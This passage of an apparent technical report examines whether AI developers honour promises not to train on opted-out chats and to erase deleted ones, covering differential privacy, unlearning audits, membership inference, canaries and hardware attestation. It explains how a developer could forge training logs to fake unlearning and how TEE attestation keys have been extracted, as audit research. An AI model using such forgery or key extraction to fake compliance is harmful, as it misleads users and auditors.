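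The guarantee gives almost no protection to someone with ten chats, and regular users have far more. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which protects one prompt rather than one person. The developer could instead define a record as everything from one account, but it would need more noise to get the same ε and would have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

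Even a guarantee for each person doesn't cover what other people write about them. Ana's husband and daughter might both ask the chatbot about her diabetes. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that people who communicate with each other may form large groups that the developer doesn't know about, which weakens the protection. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists correlated texts among the reasons the guarantee is hard to calculate for language models. This obstacle comes partly from missing records, since no developer has a list of everyone who has mentioned Ana.

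Another obstacle is that noise makes models worse. Wutschitz and colleagues think that in theory only an ε of 1 or less could be considered meaningful, although values up to 10 have protected against known attacks in practice. An ε of 10 for one record allows the same multiplier as the last row of the table. Melis and colleagues at Meta argue that these worst-case limits are often too cautious and reduce model quality too much. Their PrivacyGuard software instead runs simulated attacks on a model and measures how much they reveal. This test is useful, but a better attack might reveal more, so a good result is weak grounds for removing a label.

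*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has 1 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Its developers criticise the common practice of using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, because this leaves the much larger first training set unprotected. Retraining on the same chats also uses up more of the allowance, so four models with an ε of 1 each could have a combined ε of 4.

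Meta sometimes accepts differential privacy as grounds for reclassification, which makes sense if the company has promised not to reveal individuals' data. Differential privacy isn't sufficient grounds for T, because the training program has still read each opted-out chat and adjusted the weights in response, and even a small influence on the weights is a use.

Lowering ε and δ to zero wouldn't rescue the claim "we did not use it". Wutschitz and colleagues note that the guarantee then becomes equivalent to non-interference, provided that users have access to the data they contribute. If removing any one person's data never changes the result, a developer could remove everyone's data, one person at a time, and still get the same result, so the model would have learned nothing from any of them. This limit is mathematical, and more spending can't remove it. A developer could truthfully promise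 that no one person's chats will change its models by more than a stated amount, but that is a weaker commitment than T.

### Removing the data afterwards

Commitment D, that deleted chats are erased within 30 days, might also cover a chat's influence on a trained model if read strictly. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence. Researchers judge it by how closely the changed model matches one trained from scratch without the deleted data. This is easy for the one-parameter model: the three numbers add up to 15, so subtracting the 9 and averaging the other two gives 3. In a neural network, each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so there is no single amount to subtract.

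*Exact* unlearning means retraining. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe a cheaper version in which the developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. But at a company where users delete chats every day, every model would soon need retraining, so cost remains the main obstacle to exact unlearning.

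*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing weights, for example by taking training steps in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting the deleted text. Some methods come with a guarantee that uses the inequality from differential privacy to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted text.

### Why the weights can't prove it

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights alone. In the one-parameter example, a model that outputs 5 could have been trained on 2, 4 and 9, or on 4 and 6 without the hospital's number. Larger models can have a similar ambiguity, because each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitute batches exist under assumptions they consider realistic, and found some in experiments. A dishonest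 developer could leave its model unchanged, replace every batch in the training log that contained a deleted chat, and present the edited log as proof of retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a checker has to examine the process that produced the model.

Later research found this fraud harder to commit than it sounds. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that when a checker repeats the logged training steps, existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between hardware, so the checker could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) showed mathematically that substitutes make up a vanishingly small share of possible data. For simple models, the share shrinks in proportion to the error the checker allows, or faster. A forger would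 therefore need unusual examples, which statistical tests might pick out.

Both replies assume that the checker can see the batches and the intermediate versions of the model. In Suliman and colleagues' set-up, the checker had even run the original training. The replies make it harder to fake a log, but they don't help someone who has only the finished weights. The obstacle for that person is mathematical. An auditor may instead find that the developer never kept a complete log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to make cryptographic proofs of unlearning resistant to forged batches.

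### How well unlearning holds up

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several unlearning methods on small models. In each round they trained a model on a random half of a set of candidate batches, applied an unlearning method to remove the influence of that half, and then tried to guess which batches the model had seen. If the unlearning had worked, the guesses should have been about as good as chance. They converted the number of correct guesses into a minimum value for ε, where a large value means poor unlearning.

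On an image dataset, further training on only the remaining data scored 81.5, and reversing training steps scored 79.5. Scores this high mean there is effectively no limit on the deleted data's influence. A method with a mathematical guarantee did even worse, at 142.5, because its guarantee assumes a simpler training problem than that of a neural network. Results also varied with the data. Reversing training steps scored only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare.

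Two methods whose guarantees did apply passed the audit, but one of them scored about zero even when the researchers set its permitted ε to 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Either the method works much better than its guarantee or the audit misses some of the data's remaining influence, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The audit also took about 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each method without an applicable guarantee, and running that many on a large chatbot would be far too expensive.

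Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also reverse unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used several existing methods to remove news articles from a language model. On average, the resulting models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles. After the researchers rounded each weight to one of a few values so that it could be stored in 4 bits, the figure rose to about 54%. They explain that the forgetting depends on the weights staying within a narrow range, and rounding moves them out of it.

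The remedy helped only partly. In one test, compression raised the score for knowledge of the deleted articles from 28.9 to 50.1, and the remedy brought it back to 28.3. But compression also raised the score for repeating the articles word for word from zero to 25.0, and the remedy reduced that only to 21.1. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a method removed only what it was supposed to remove. One method left no detectable knowledge of the deleted articles, but it also wiped out the model's knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep.

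Compression doesn't undo every unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, the knowledge score for deleted news articles rose from about 19 to 29, while the score for deleted books fell from about 31 to 25. A checker should still test the compressed version if the public uses that version.

### Indirect routes into training

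A chat can influence a model without appearing in its training set. For example, a developer may use users' ratings of chats to train a scorer, also called a reward model, and then use the scorer's output to train the chatbot. The chatbot receives only numbers from the scorer, so searching its training set for a rated chat would find nothing. If the developer hasn't labelled the ratings, the record needed to trace them is missing. Working out how much one rating changed the chatbot is a separate, mathematical problem, which is harder than usual because the rating's influence has passed through two rounds of training.

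Synthetic data can also carry the influence of users' data from one model to another. Suppose a developer trains model A on users' chats, has it write a million practice conversations, and trains model B on those. Under the cautious labelling rule, B inherits A's restrictions, even if no sentence in the practice conversations matches anything a user wrote. To apply the rule, the developer needs a record of which model wrote each text. If a user then deletes a chat and the developer retrains only A without it, B still contains whatever the old version of A passed on. Retraining both would solve this but take more computing. Differential privacy works better here, because anything computed from a model trained with it has the same guarantee, as long as the developer doesn't use the original chats again.

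Paraphrasing chats does not necessarily remove personal facts. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that another model had paraphrased, so that the wording varied from copy to copy, and the models could still supply people's details. When there were many copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

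A model can also infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. If someone asks which cheeses are safe to eat, how to treat nausea and when to tell an employer, a model can infer that she is pregnant even if she never says so. Wei and colleagues tested a related kind of leak by attaching random usernames to chats used in training, then asking the model to match a description of a person to one of ten usernames. At best, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and only for chats that had appeared 64 times in training. When they gave it the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance.

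Data-use rules are hard to apply to inferred facts mainly because records of those facts are missing. A filter can remove a name or a diagnosis that a user typed, but a fact that nobody typed has no entry to label unless a program stores it. If a program stores its guess that a user is pregnant, the developer can label that guess and delete it along with the chats, but the developer can't look up a guess that exists only in a model's weights.

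## Can outsiders tell from a model's behaviour what data it was trained on?

People outside a company usually can't see a commercial model's weights or training data, but they can send the model text and study its responses. Training on a text tends to make a model slightly better at predicting it. Membership inference uses this effect to estimate whether a given record was in the training set. It works poorly on single ordinary chats, so users who test their own chats can't reliably check commitment T, the promise not to train on opted-out users' chats, without the developer's help. It works much better on text that someone has prepared as a test before the developer receives it.

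### How a membership test works

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. To test a record x of n tokens, the tester calculates the model's loss:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A low loss means the model predicted the record well. A loss of 3, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. The simplest test flags every record whose loss is below a chosen threshold.

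Low loss on a text is by itself weak evidence that a model was trained on it, because a standard rental contract is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on that copy. Better tests try to measure whether the loss is unusually low for the particular text. Some compare it with the loss of a second model, and others look only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presents a stronger test that uses many reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. The tester checks which group the target model's score resembles. An outsider usually can't do this for a commercial chatbot. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the more realistic case where an auditor has one finished model and cannot train any others.

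Two rates describe how well a test works. The true positive rate is the share of used records that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused records that it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a record raises both. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a random used record scores higher than a random unused one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy doesn't show whether a test can identify any record with confidence, and that researchers should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.

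### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a tester checks 10,000 chats from users who opted out, and the developer has wrongly trained on 100 of them. A test with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 40 of those 100 chats. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 chats that the developer never used. The developer trained on only 40 of the 139 flagged chats, about 29%.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
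|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The last row is closest to what current tests achieve on single texts. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests on language models trained for three passes over the same texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tests identified between 4% and 6% of the training texts on average, and the best result for any one test was 20%.

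Earlier studies reported better results, partly because they had compared texts of different ages. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a well-known test that had scored an AUC of about 0.7 at distinguishing Wikipedia articles written before a model's training cutoff from later ones. When the used and unused articles came from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5, which is chance. When the researchers replaced the older articles with equally old ones that the model had never trained on, the score was 0.7 again, so the test was detecting the articles' age. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites similar results for models with up to 12 billion parameters, where tests did barely better than chance. One explanation is that these models are trained on most of their text only about once.

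*AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could identify recordings used to train three audio models. Existing methods performed close to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, and the paper's own method reached about 0.60.

Many chatbots also hide their probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model the start of a document, collected many continuations and measured how much they overlapped with the document's actual text. This gave an AUC of up to 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on a benchmark with the same difference in age between used and unused articles. GPT-4o and other newer models were harder to test.

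### Why the false positive rate is hard to measure

The calculation above assumed the tester knew the false positive rate. To measure it, the tester needs to know how the model would have scored the chat if the developer had not trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would mean retraining the model without the chat. Outsiders don't have the training set, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

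Testers compare the model's behaviour on the suspect texts with its behaviour on texts they know the developer didn't use, which works only if the two sets are comparable. Articles from after the training cutoff mention new events, and unpublished drafts are less polished than the final versions. Publication can also influence the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novel, because so many Wikipedia pages discuss Harry Potter.

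Private chats mostly avoid this last problem, since few people quote them, but comparable unused chats are hard to find. A user could try conversations with another company's chatbot, but the replies would be in a different model's style. Small differences matter, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even randomly withheld blog posts by one author differed from the posts used in training.

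### Paraphrases and near-duplicates

Ertan and colleagues considered how a membership test would hold up in a legal dispute with three parties. A prosecutor presents a text and claims the developer trained on it. The developer controls the training data and may have reworded the text before using it. A judge, who can't see the training data, has to set a threshold and decide. The researchers argue that the verdict should not depend on whether the developer paraphrased the text, as long as its meaning stayed the same.

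Researchers checked whether current tests can still detect training data after it has been paraphrased. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on texts from five sources, repeated the training with paraphrased versions, and tested the models with the original wording each time. With a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, the strongest test's AUC on Wikipedia text fell from 0.90 to 0.75 after paraphrasing, and to 0.57 when the researchers also removed names, numbers and dates. For scientific papers, the share of training texts detected at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 20% to 8% after paraphrasing, and to about 1% after the removals.

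Paraphrasing did not remove every trace. When the researchers trained all the weights, the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, but the scores shifted enough that a judge would struggle to choose a reliable threshold. Ertan and colleagues also argue that the models kept the meaning of the paraphrased texts, because other language models rated their answers about as highly as before. This evidence is weaker, since training on the original texts raised those ratings by only about two or three points.

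A developer can weaken a membership test's signal without trying to hide anything, because programs that remove names and contact details from chats before training also change the wording the test depends on.

Similar texts cause the opposite error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied news articles, which websites often republish with small changes. They trained 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and controlled whether each copy saw a particular article, its near-duplicates, both or neither. They set the test's threshold in the usual way, so that it would wrongly flag 1% of articles for models that had seen neither. For models that had seen only the near-duplicates, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of articles.

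Removing the closest matches from the training data and retraining didn't solve the problem. The looser matches that remained still caused false alarms for 92% to 99% of articles, at a threshold meant to allow 5%. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the test then caught almost none of the training articles that had no near-duplicates there. Paraphrases with hardly any wording in common caused far fewer false alarms, about 10%.

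A membership test could easily flag a chat that the developer never trained on. Suppose two colleagues paste the same contract into a chatbot, and only one of them has opted out. If the developer trains on the other colleague's chat, the test may flag both, even though the developer has kept its promise. Liu and colleagues found that the test was very good at detecting whether a model had seen some version of an article, with an AUC of 0.98. They recommend that auditors report only whether the model has seen some version of a text, and give no verdict on the exact record unless they can rule out near-duplicates.

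### Pooling many weak signals

Dataset inference tests a whole collection of texts at once. Suppose training raises a chat's score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which is far too little to notice in one chat. If a tester compares 1,000 suspect chats with 1,000 comparable unused ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/1000), or about 0.045 standard deviations, so the expected difference is more than twice the standard error.

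Maini and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for language models. The owner of the texts supplies a suspect set and a private comparison set, and an arbiter with access to the model's loss runs these steps:

1. Split both sets in half.
2. Run many different membership tests on every text.
3. Use the first halves to learn which tests are informative for this kind of text, and how much weight to give each.
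4. Combine the tests into one score for each text in the second halves, and check whether the suspect texts score significantly differently from the comparison texts.

With about 1,000 texts, this method correctly identified training data from every part of a large public collection, and it raised no false alarms when neither set had been used in training. The number of samples needed varies a lot. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) reports needing 20 recordings for a model with a small training set and about 900 for another.

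The comparison set is still the main weakness of these tests. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) compared several of them and found that just over 60% of their results were correct. Maini and colleagues' method worked in a controlled setting but became unreliable when the suspect and comparison data might have differed in ways other than whether the model was trained on them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that doesn't need the model's probabilities. When the suspect and comparison data were closely matched, this version wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not been trained on the suspect data in one experiment, and 3 of 20 in another.

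A regular chatbot user may well have 1,000 chats, and a business customer will have many more, but neither is likely to have 1,000 similar chats that the developer never received.

### Planting random text

A tester can create comparable data in advance instead of searching for it. Suppose that a user who has opted out generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and includes it in a chat. This string is a canary, which is distinctive data planted so that testers can detect its later influence on a model. When the developer releases a new model, the user ranks all 1,000 strings from lowest to highest loss under that model. If the developer didn't train on the chat, the canary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so a first place gives p = 0.001.

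More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that if the tester reports a violation whenever the canary ranks among the top k of N candidates, the false positive rate is at most k/N. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data. It does require the tester to choose the canary at random and keep it from reaching the training set by another route, such as a second account that allows training.

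The p-value is the chance of a false alarm if the developer kept its promise, not the chance that it did. If 1,000 users each plant a canary and the developer trains on none of them, about one user should still see their canary rank first by chance. Testers should therefore announce their canaries beforehand and report every result, including the failures.

Canaries can also miss real violations. A single copy of a string may leave no measurable trace in a large model, and a data-cleaning program may delete anything that looks random. Detection is even harder if the developer trains with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) shows that under the simplest form of this guarantee, the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate multiplied by e^ε. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test could catch more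 than about 2.7% of the canaries, even if the developer had trained on all of them.

### Marking code in advance

*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to computer code, using marks that look ordinary. Its program picks a variable in a file and finds 100 names that are about equally plausible there. It chooses one at random and renames the variable throughout the file. In one example, `task` becomes `thread`. The code works as before, and the code's author keeps a record of the alternatives.

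To test a model later, an auditor checks how highly it ranks the chosen name among the 100. If the developer didn't train on the file, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely and the average is 50.5. Training on the file pushes the rank towards 1. The program adds up the ranks of all the marks in a repository (a project's collection of files) and flags the repository if the total is too low. A repository of ten files has about 30 marks, whose ranks should total about 1,515 by chance. A threshold of about 1,255, or an average rank of just under 42, would keep the false positive rate at 5%.

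Qu and colleagues marked 1% of the repositories in a large public dataset and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset twice. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, their marking method, RepoMark, identified 92% of the marked repositories. The best rival marking method identified 54%, and dataset inference, which needs no marks, identified 19%. RepoMark identified 74% of marked repositories with ten files and 100% of those with 50 or more.

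The marks were also hard to remove. When the researchers acted as a developer and renamed as many suspicious variables as they could, RepoMark still detected about two thirds of the repositories. The renaming also reduced the share of programming test problems the model could solve within 100 attempts, from 15.2% to 12.8%.

A company could use this method on private code that its employees paste into an AI programming tool, marking each account's copy differently. The company would have to mark the code before anyone pasted it, so the method can't help with existing models. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each name. Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order a developer to provide them.

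### Behavioural canaries

All these methods look for traces of particular text, but some kinds of training leave hardly any. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a paper by three Google researchers, addresses this problem for documents that users upload or connect to a chatbot. Many developers say they don't train on such documents by default, particularly those of business customers. The paper examines whether an outsider could detect a developer breaking that promise by using the documents in reinforcement learning.

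Ordinary training adjusts a model to make each word of a text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a reward model trained on users' ratings scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A user's document in this data is only part of the question. Training never rewards the model for repeating the document, so its wording leaves little trace. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by planting random strings in documents. A test for those strings had an AUC of 0.54, indistinguishable from guessing.

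They therefore tried to plant a habit. The auditor opens an ordinary account and prepares many chats, each with three parts:

- **A marker in the document.** This is a short label containing a random code, placed near the beginning.
- **An instruction in the question.** It tells the model to insert a certain pattern in its answer if the document contains the marker. The most effective pattern was a meaningless string of capital letters, such as ZXYPRKLMQST.
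- **Biased ratings.** When the marker is present, the auditor is slightly more likely to approve answers that contain the pattern and slightly less likely to approve those that don't.

If the developer trains on the documents together with the questions, answers and ratings, the reward model can learn to reward the pattern when the marker is present. The chatbot may then learn a weak version of this preference. If the developer leaves the documents out, neither model can learn the connection, because the marker is absent from their training data.

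To detect the habit, the auditor takes new documents and makes two versions of each, one with the marker and one without. For each pair, the auditor asks the same question and measures how likely the model is to produce the pattern m at a fixed point in its answer. The score is the average of

log p(m | document with marker) − log p(m | document without marker).

A score of zero means that the marker makes no difference. Chen and colleagues found a small effect. On question-answering tasks, models trained on the documents scored about 0.08 on average, meaning the marker made the pattern about 8% more likely. Users would not notice this, but it shows up in an average over many documents.

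The researchers trained 100 small models on these tasks, half with the documents and half without. About 1% of the training examples were the auditor's. They set the threshold so that 10% of the compliant models would fail, and the test caught 67% of the violating ones, with an AUC of 0.756. It caught 60% on a second set of tasks, which involved summarising meetings. Both figures are uncertain because each comes from only 50 violating models. The researchers' interval for the 67% figure runs from 33% to 77%.

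Most of the signal disappeared between the reward model and the chatbot. The reward model's preference for the pattern was 0.48 on the question-answering tasks, and the chatbot's was 0.08. One number is a difference in reward and the other a difference in log-probability, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The effect was also weaker when the auditor's planted chats made up only 0.5% of the training examples, and it was close to zero at 0.1%.

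Chen and colleagues think that an auditor could supply 1% of the training data, because reinforcement learning uses relatively little of it. They cite training sets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, which would require roughly 300 to 1,400 planted chats. But those chats have to be among the ones the developer selects. If a developer chose 100,000 examples at random from 10 million chats, the auditor would have to plant about 100,000 chats to reach 1%. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the method against a developer's filtering, or with a much larger and more varied set of ratings.

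Outsiders would also lack the 50 models known to be compliant that the researchers used to set their threshold. They might instead choose the marker at random from 1,000 candidates and rank the candidates' scores, as with planted strings. The test also requires the model's probabilities. Some of OpenAI's and Google's interfaces for programmers provide these, but typically only for the most likely words at each point, which may not include a random string of capitals. An auditor could instead count how often the pattern appears in many answers, but this would cost much more.

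The method also doesn't fit commitment T very well. In the experiments, the compliant developer still trained on users' questions, answers and ratings, leaving out only the documents. A developer that did this with opted-out chats would break T but still pass the test. The ratings are also a problem because a developer with an exception for rated chats, such as OpenAI, may be allowed to use any planted chats that the auditor rates.

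### What a result says about commitment T

How much a positive result proves depends on the method. A positive membership test on one ordinary chat is weak evidence, for the reasons above. If the model ranks a canary from an opted-out account first among 1,000 candidates, that is strong evidence that the canary reached the training data. If several independent canaries rank first, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

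Even then, the developer may not have broken its promise. It may have used the chat under an exception for safety reviews, or the user may have sent it before opting out. A careful tester would use a new account, opt out before sending anything, rate no responses and avoid material that a safety system might flag. If the canary still turned up, the developer would have to explain how it got there, because the test can't show whether the cause was, for example, a deliberate decision or a lost opt-out label.

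A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer trains on users' documents, and a behavioural canary works as well as it did in the experiments. A positive result would raise that estimate to 63%, and a negative one would lower it to 8%. If the developer's filters had removed most of the planted chats, a negative result would hardly change the estimate.

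Testers can make negative results more informative by planting similar canaries in accounts that allow training. If those canaries show up in the model and the ones from opted-out accounts don't, the opt-out is probably having an effect. If neither group shows up, the test wasn't sensitive enough to show whether the opt-out works. Outsiders would still be unable to detect some breaches of T. For example, they can't query a safety classifier that the developer uses only internally, so they can't test what data it was trained on.

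Developers could make these tests considerably stronger by giving auditors access to the model's probabilities, which would let them rank canaries and run dataset inference. Proboszcz and colleagues also ask developers to reserve data that they never train on. For T, a developer could set aside a random 1% of opted-out chats as soon as they arrived and exclude them from all training. If the developer was keeping its promise, the model should give these chats and the other opted-out chats similar scores. The auditor would have to be sure that the reserved chats had stayed out of training, and someone would have to store private conversations for longer than users might like.

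Developers already plant canaries for their own purposes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to insert them directly into the training set and measure how much the finished model reveals. This shows how sensitive a test is, but it doesn't check the opt-out, because the canaries bypass the program meant to exclude opted-out chats. To check that program, the canaries have to arrive through the app like any other chat.

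An auditor with access to the training set wouldn't need the model. They could send canaries from opted-out accounts, wait for the developer to assemble its next training set and search it for them. Finding one would show that the chat had entered the training set, though the search could miss a chat that the developer had reworded. Liu and colleagues also conclude that proof about an exact record has to come from inspecting the training set or from documentation such as signed manifests and access logs.

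## Can a developer prove how it handled data without opening its systems?

Developers have reasons not to let outsiders search their training sets, which contain other people's conversations and would be useful to competitors. A developer can instead supply evidence that outsiders can check themselves, such as a signed record of what went into a model, a statement signed by a server's processor showing what software is on the server, or a mathematical proof about a training run. Each of these is generally more expensive to produce than the one before it, but requires less trust in the developer. However, each piece of evidence covers only certain files, machines or runs, while commitments T (no training on opted-out chats) and D (erasing deleted chats within 30 days) cover everything the developer does with those chats.

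### Signed records of training

A bill of materials for AI lists the datasets, software and earlier models that went into a new model. If the developer writes the list by hand, readers have to trust the developer that it is right. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that compiles the list automatically while training the model.

An engineer uploads to a training platform a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes over the data. The platform trains the model and computes a hash of every input and output. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes it. The platform signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the list, and anyone with a copy of the dataset can hash it and check the result against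 the list.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds on the researchers' test machine, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Readers have to trust the platform's operator, which Vandendriessche and colleagues intend to be a neutral third party, perhaps backed by a consumer protection agency. Engineers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The platform therefore supports only a few approved kinds of training, for models that classify or predict from tables and images. A large AI developer writes its own training programs and runs them on its own chips, so the developer would sign the record instead of a neutral operator.

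Even an accurate record would leave most of T unchecked. Suppose the list for a chatbot includes a file called `training_set` and its hash. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show whose chats are in it. An outsider would also need lineage records connecting the file to the original chats, and the opt-out setting for each chat. AIBoMGen covers only the training step and leaves linking the records into a full history for later work.

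Hashes can still stop a developer from substituting different data later. If it publishes a hash of each training set and a regulator then asks for the data, the developer can't hand over a cleaned-up version, because the hash wouldn't match. Cryptographers call this kind of hash a commitment, which is unrelated to a data-use commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two requirements for a cryptographic commitment: it must reveal nothing about the data, and nobody must be able to pass off different data as the original.

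### Attestation by protected hardware

Some AMD and Intel processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement of exactly which software it has loaded there. This is called attestation, and it shifts much of the trust from the developer to the companies that make processors.

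WhatsApp uses this hardware for AI features such as summarising unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, the check has three main steps:

1. When a server starts, its processor hashes the core software, which then checks the hashes of the programs it loads. These hashes are the server's measurements.
2. When a phone connects, it sends a random number. The processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and a new encryption key. It signs with a secret key that AMD certifies as belonging to that particular chip.
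3. The phone checks the signature against AMD's certificate and confirms that Cloudflare, an internet company, has logged the software. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

The phone then encrypts its request so that only this server can read it. The measurements identify the program but don't show what it does, so someone also has to examine it. Meta says the server has no database and keeps nothing after answering a request. The company makes the program files available to eligible researchers, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

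Apple introduced a similar service, *Private Cloud Compute*, in 2024. It promises to use each request only to answer it and to delete the data afterwards. Apple left out remote login tools and general-purpose logging, which administrators could otherwise use to copy requests. Each server also picks new random storage keys whenever it restarts, which makes previously stored data unreadable. Apple's devices send requests only to servers running software listed in a public log, and Apple promises to publish that software within 90 days. If Apple started keeping requests, it would therefore have to publish the program that kept them, though the program might run for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could read it.

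Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service was being extended to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple controls the software there and Google runs the machines. The attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google made the underlying server software open source so that others could inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

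Google's Private AI Compute service gave outsiders less to check when the security company NCC Group reviewed it in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on that review, which took 100 person-days. The user's phone trusted a key built into its software, and a central Google system checked the servers' attestations for the phone. The reviewers concluded that this protected users well against a rogue employee. But Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data, for example by having the central system approve a modified server. Google had published hashes of its software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later.

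This limitation is important here because a developer that decides to train on opted-out chats is acting as a whole organisation. Anderson and colleagues saw no practical way to remove Google's power completely. In theory, a server could compute on a request without decrypting it, but the known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

### What audits and attacks have found

Before Meta launched its service, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems with it, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. For example, the servers loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken its measurement. An insider could have used those files to add a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The attestation also lacked a random number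 from the phone, so anyone who broke into one server could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate that server indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. A separate audit by NCC Group listed another 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. These results suggest that a valid attestation from a system nobody has audited is weak evidence. They don't mean that the approach failed, since Meta paid for the audits and corrected the serious faults.

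Other researchers have attacked the hardware. In 2025, two teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets by attaching a device to its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such equipment at under $1,000. One of the attacks recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations, which would let an operator produce a valid report for software it isn't running. Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their guarantees. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way the processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix, and notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack.

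Guards are less reassuring when the developer employs them, because a developer that runs its own data centre has the physical access these attacks need. *Proof of Cloud* suggests combining the attestation with a signed statement from a cloud provider that the machine is in its building. That helps if the provider and the developer are separate companies, as in Apple's arrangement with Google. Even so, some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors.

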